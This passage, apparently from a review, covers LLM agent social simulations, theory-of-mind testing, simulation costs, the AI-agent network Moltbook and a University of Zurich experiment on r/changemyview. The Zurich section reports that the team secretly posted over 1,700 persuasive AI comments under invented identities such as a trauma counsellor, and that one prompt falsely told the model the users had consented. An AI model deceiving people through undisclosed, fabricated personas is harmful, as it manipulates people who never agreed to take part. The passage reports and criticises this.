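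Builders' best reply is to make each agent match a real person. In 2024, Park and colleagues created agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced the participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Larooij and Törnberg left this study out of their review because the agents don't interact. Interaction is central to the disagreement because agents that answer a survey accurately could still argue, gossip or follow the crowd in ways that people wouldn't. Builders can also compare the whole group's behaviour with human data, but when the OASIS team did this, they found a difference between the agents and people.

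Others would limit what simulations are used for. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises concerns about bias and a lack of variety in agents' behaviour, but suggests that the central question may not be whether to use language models at all. *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* (Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues, 2025), written for researchers in the older field of agent-based simulation, likewise raises concerns but sees productive uses. The critics have themselves published a simulation of social media, in 2025, and think the method may be most useful for exploring ideas at an early stage.

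A theory of mind test can measure whether a language model keeps track of what other accounts know without settling this dispute, because those accounts don't have to behave like people. A researcher who wants to conclude that the model would understand human users does need accounts that behave like people. Four other problems affect both kinds of study.

Accounts run by the same model may predict each other unusually easily, as in teams of copies. They also share the model's general knowledge, so a fact meant to be private to one account may already be part of that shared knowledge. Testers can reduce these problems by using several models and invented facts.

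Groups of simple agents can produce complicated patterns. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, neighbourhoods become segregated because each household moves according to a basic preference about its neighbours. *Project Sid* reports that a joke religion, Pastafarianism, spread through a population of 500 agents, and counts an agent as a direct convert once it says "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster". A program in which agents sometimes repeat words they have heard could produce a similar curve. Echo chambers and herding are therefore weak evidence of theory of mind unless researchers show that simpler agents don't produce them too.

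Two accounts may start discussing the same topic because one anticipated the other's interest, or because the feed showed both of them the same post. Changing the feed's algorithm changes what each account knows, and therefore how difficult the test is. Researchers should report the algorithm, record which posts it showed each account, and repeat the test with at least one other feed algorithm.

Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a simulation in which 100 agents each make ten model calls per step for 100 steps, or 100,000 calls in total. At June 2025 prices, with 100 input and 100 output tokens (short pieces of text) per call, one run costs $5 with GPT-4.1 nano and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs of every combination, would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the GPT-4.1 total as half a million, which doesn't match their own prices.) Real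 prompts are much longer because they include a profile, memories and posts. With 2,000 input tokens per call, one GPT-4.1 run would cost $480. Asking about all 999,000 pairs of accounts would take ten times as many calls as their example run.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Testing on a real platform avoids the question of whether simulated users are realistic, but it can harm people. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview revealed that a University of Zurich team had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum, where Reddit users post opinions and credit replies that change their minds. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

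In a draft paper, the team reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments. For some comments, a language model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. These personalised comments succeeded about 18% of the time, compared with about 17% for comments written without this information. The difference is too small to show that personalisation helped. The experiment is therefore evidence that AI can be persuasive, but not that it persuaded people by understanding them individually. Moore and colleagues found much the same with o3.

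The main objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. Users of the forum were discussing personal and sometimes painful subjects with someone who didn't exist, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. One of the team's prompts falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The researchers replied that telling users would have spoiled the experiment, that they had checked every comment before posting it, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

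The question could have been studied without secrecy. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using existing posts from the same forum, without posting any AI comments there. Such a test can't show how the original poster would have reacted, but researchers could get some of that evidence from a simulated platform or from volunteers who know they may meet AI accounts.

### Moltbook

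Moltbook is a Reddit-like network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Many of the agents also work as personal assistants or programmers for the people who run them. These owners can set up their agents as they like, and nobody assigns the agents profiles or makes them take turns, so Moltbook isn't a simulation.

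Moltbook is less active than its headline numbers suggest. A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, so more than a million agents had presumably never posted. Attention is also very uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes.

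People may have written some of the posts on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a network without human users, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that early checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account were weak or absent. A clever exchange on the platform could therefore reflect a person's theory of mind rather than a model's.

The most informative study, *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested the network instead of just observing it. It used accounts disguised as ordinary agents to post three kinds of task. In the arithmetic task, one account asked a question and others supplied the necessary facts in separate comments.

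| Task | Posts | Posts with any outside reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | 4 posts received a correct answer |
| Arithmetic with the facts split between comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 12 attempted answers were correct |
| Continue a sequence of numbers | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7% of the exam questions by itself, while the network answered about 0.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a lack of interaction rather than ability, and the arithmetic results support this. Hardly any agents attempted an answer, but those that did could nearly always combine the facts.

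However, agents may have ignored these posts because they were dull, or because thousands of exam questions from unknown accounts looked like spam. Moltbook posts average about eight comments, far more than the test posts received, though a few popular posts probably account for much of this. Li and colleagues also checked the rest of the network and found that conversations rarely went beyond a single round of replies, even under popular posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise suggests that the activity may be "a thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, with little sustained exchange.

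None of this measures theory of mind directly. Any agent could read all the comments under the arithmetic posts, so it didn't have to work out who knew what. An agent's silence is also ambiguous, because it might have understood what another agent needed but had no reason to help. Moltbook's public record shows who posted what, but not which posts each agent read, so researchers can't check an agent's beliefs about others as they could on a simulated platform.

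Disguised test accounts are easier to justify on Moltbook than on r/changemyview, because on Moltbook they mainly deceive software. But the agents' owners pay for the replies, and some agents have access to their owners' private information. Researchers should still ask an agent's owner for permission before testing what the agent will reveal.
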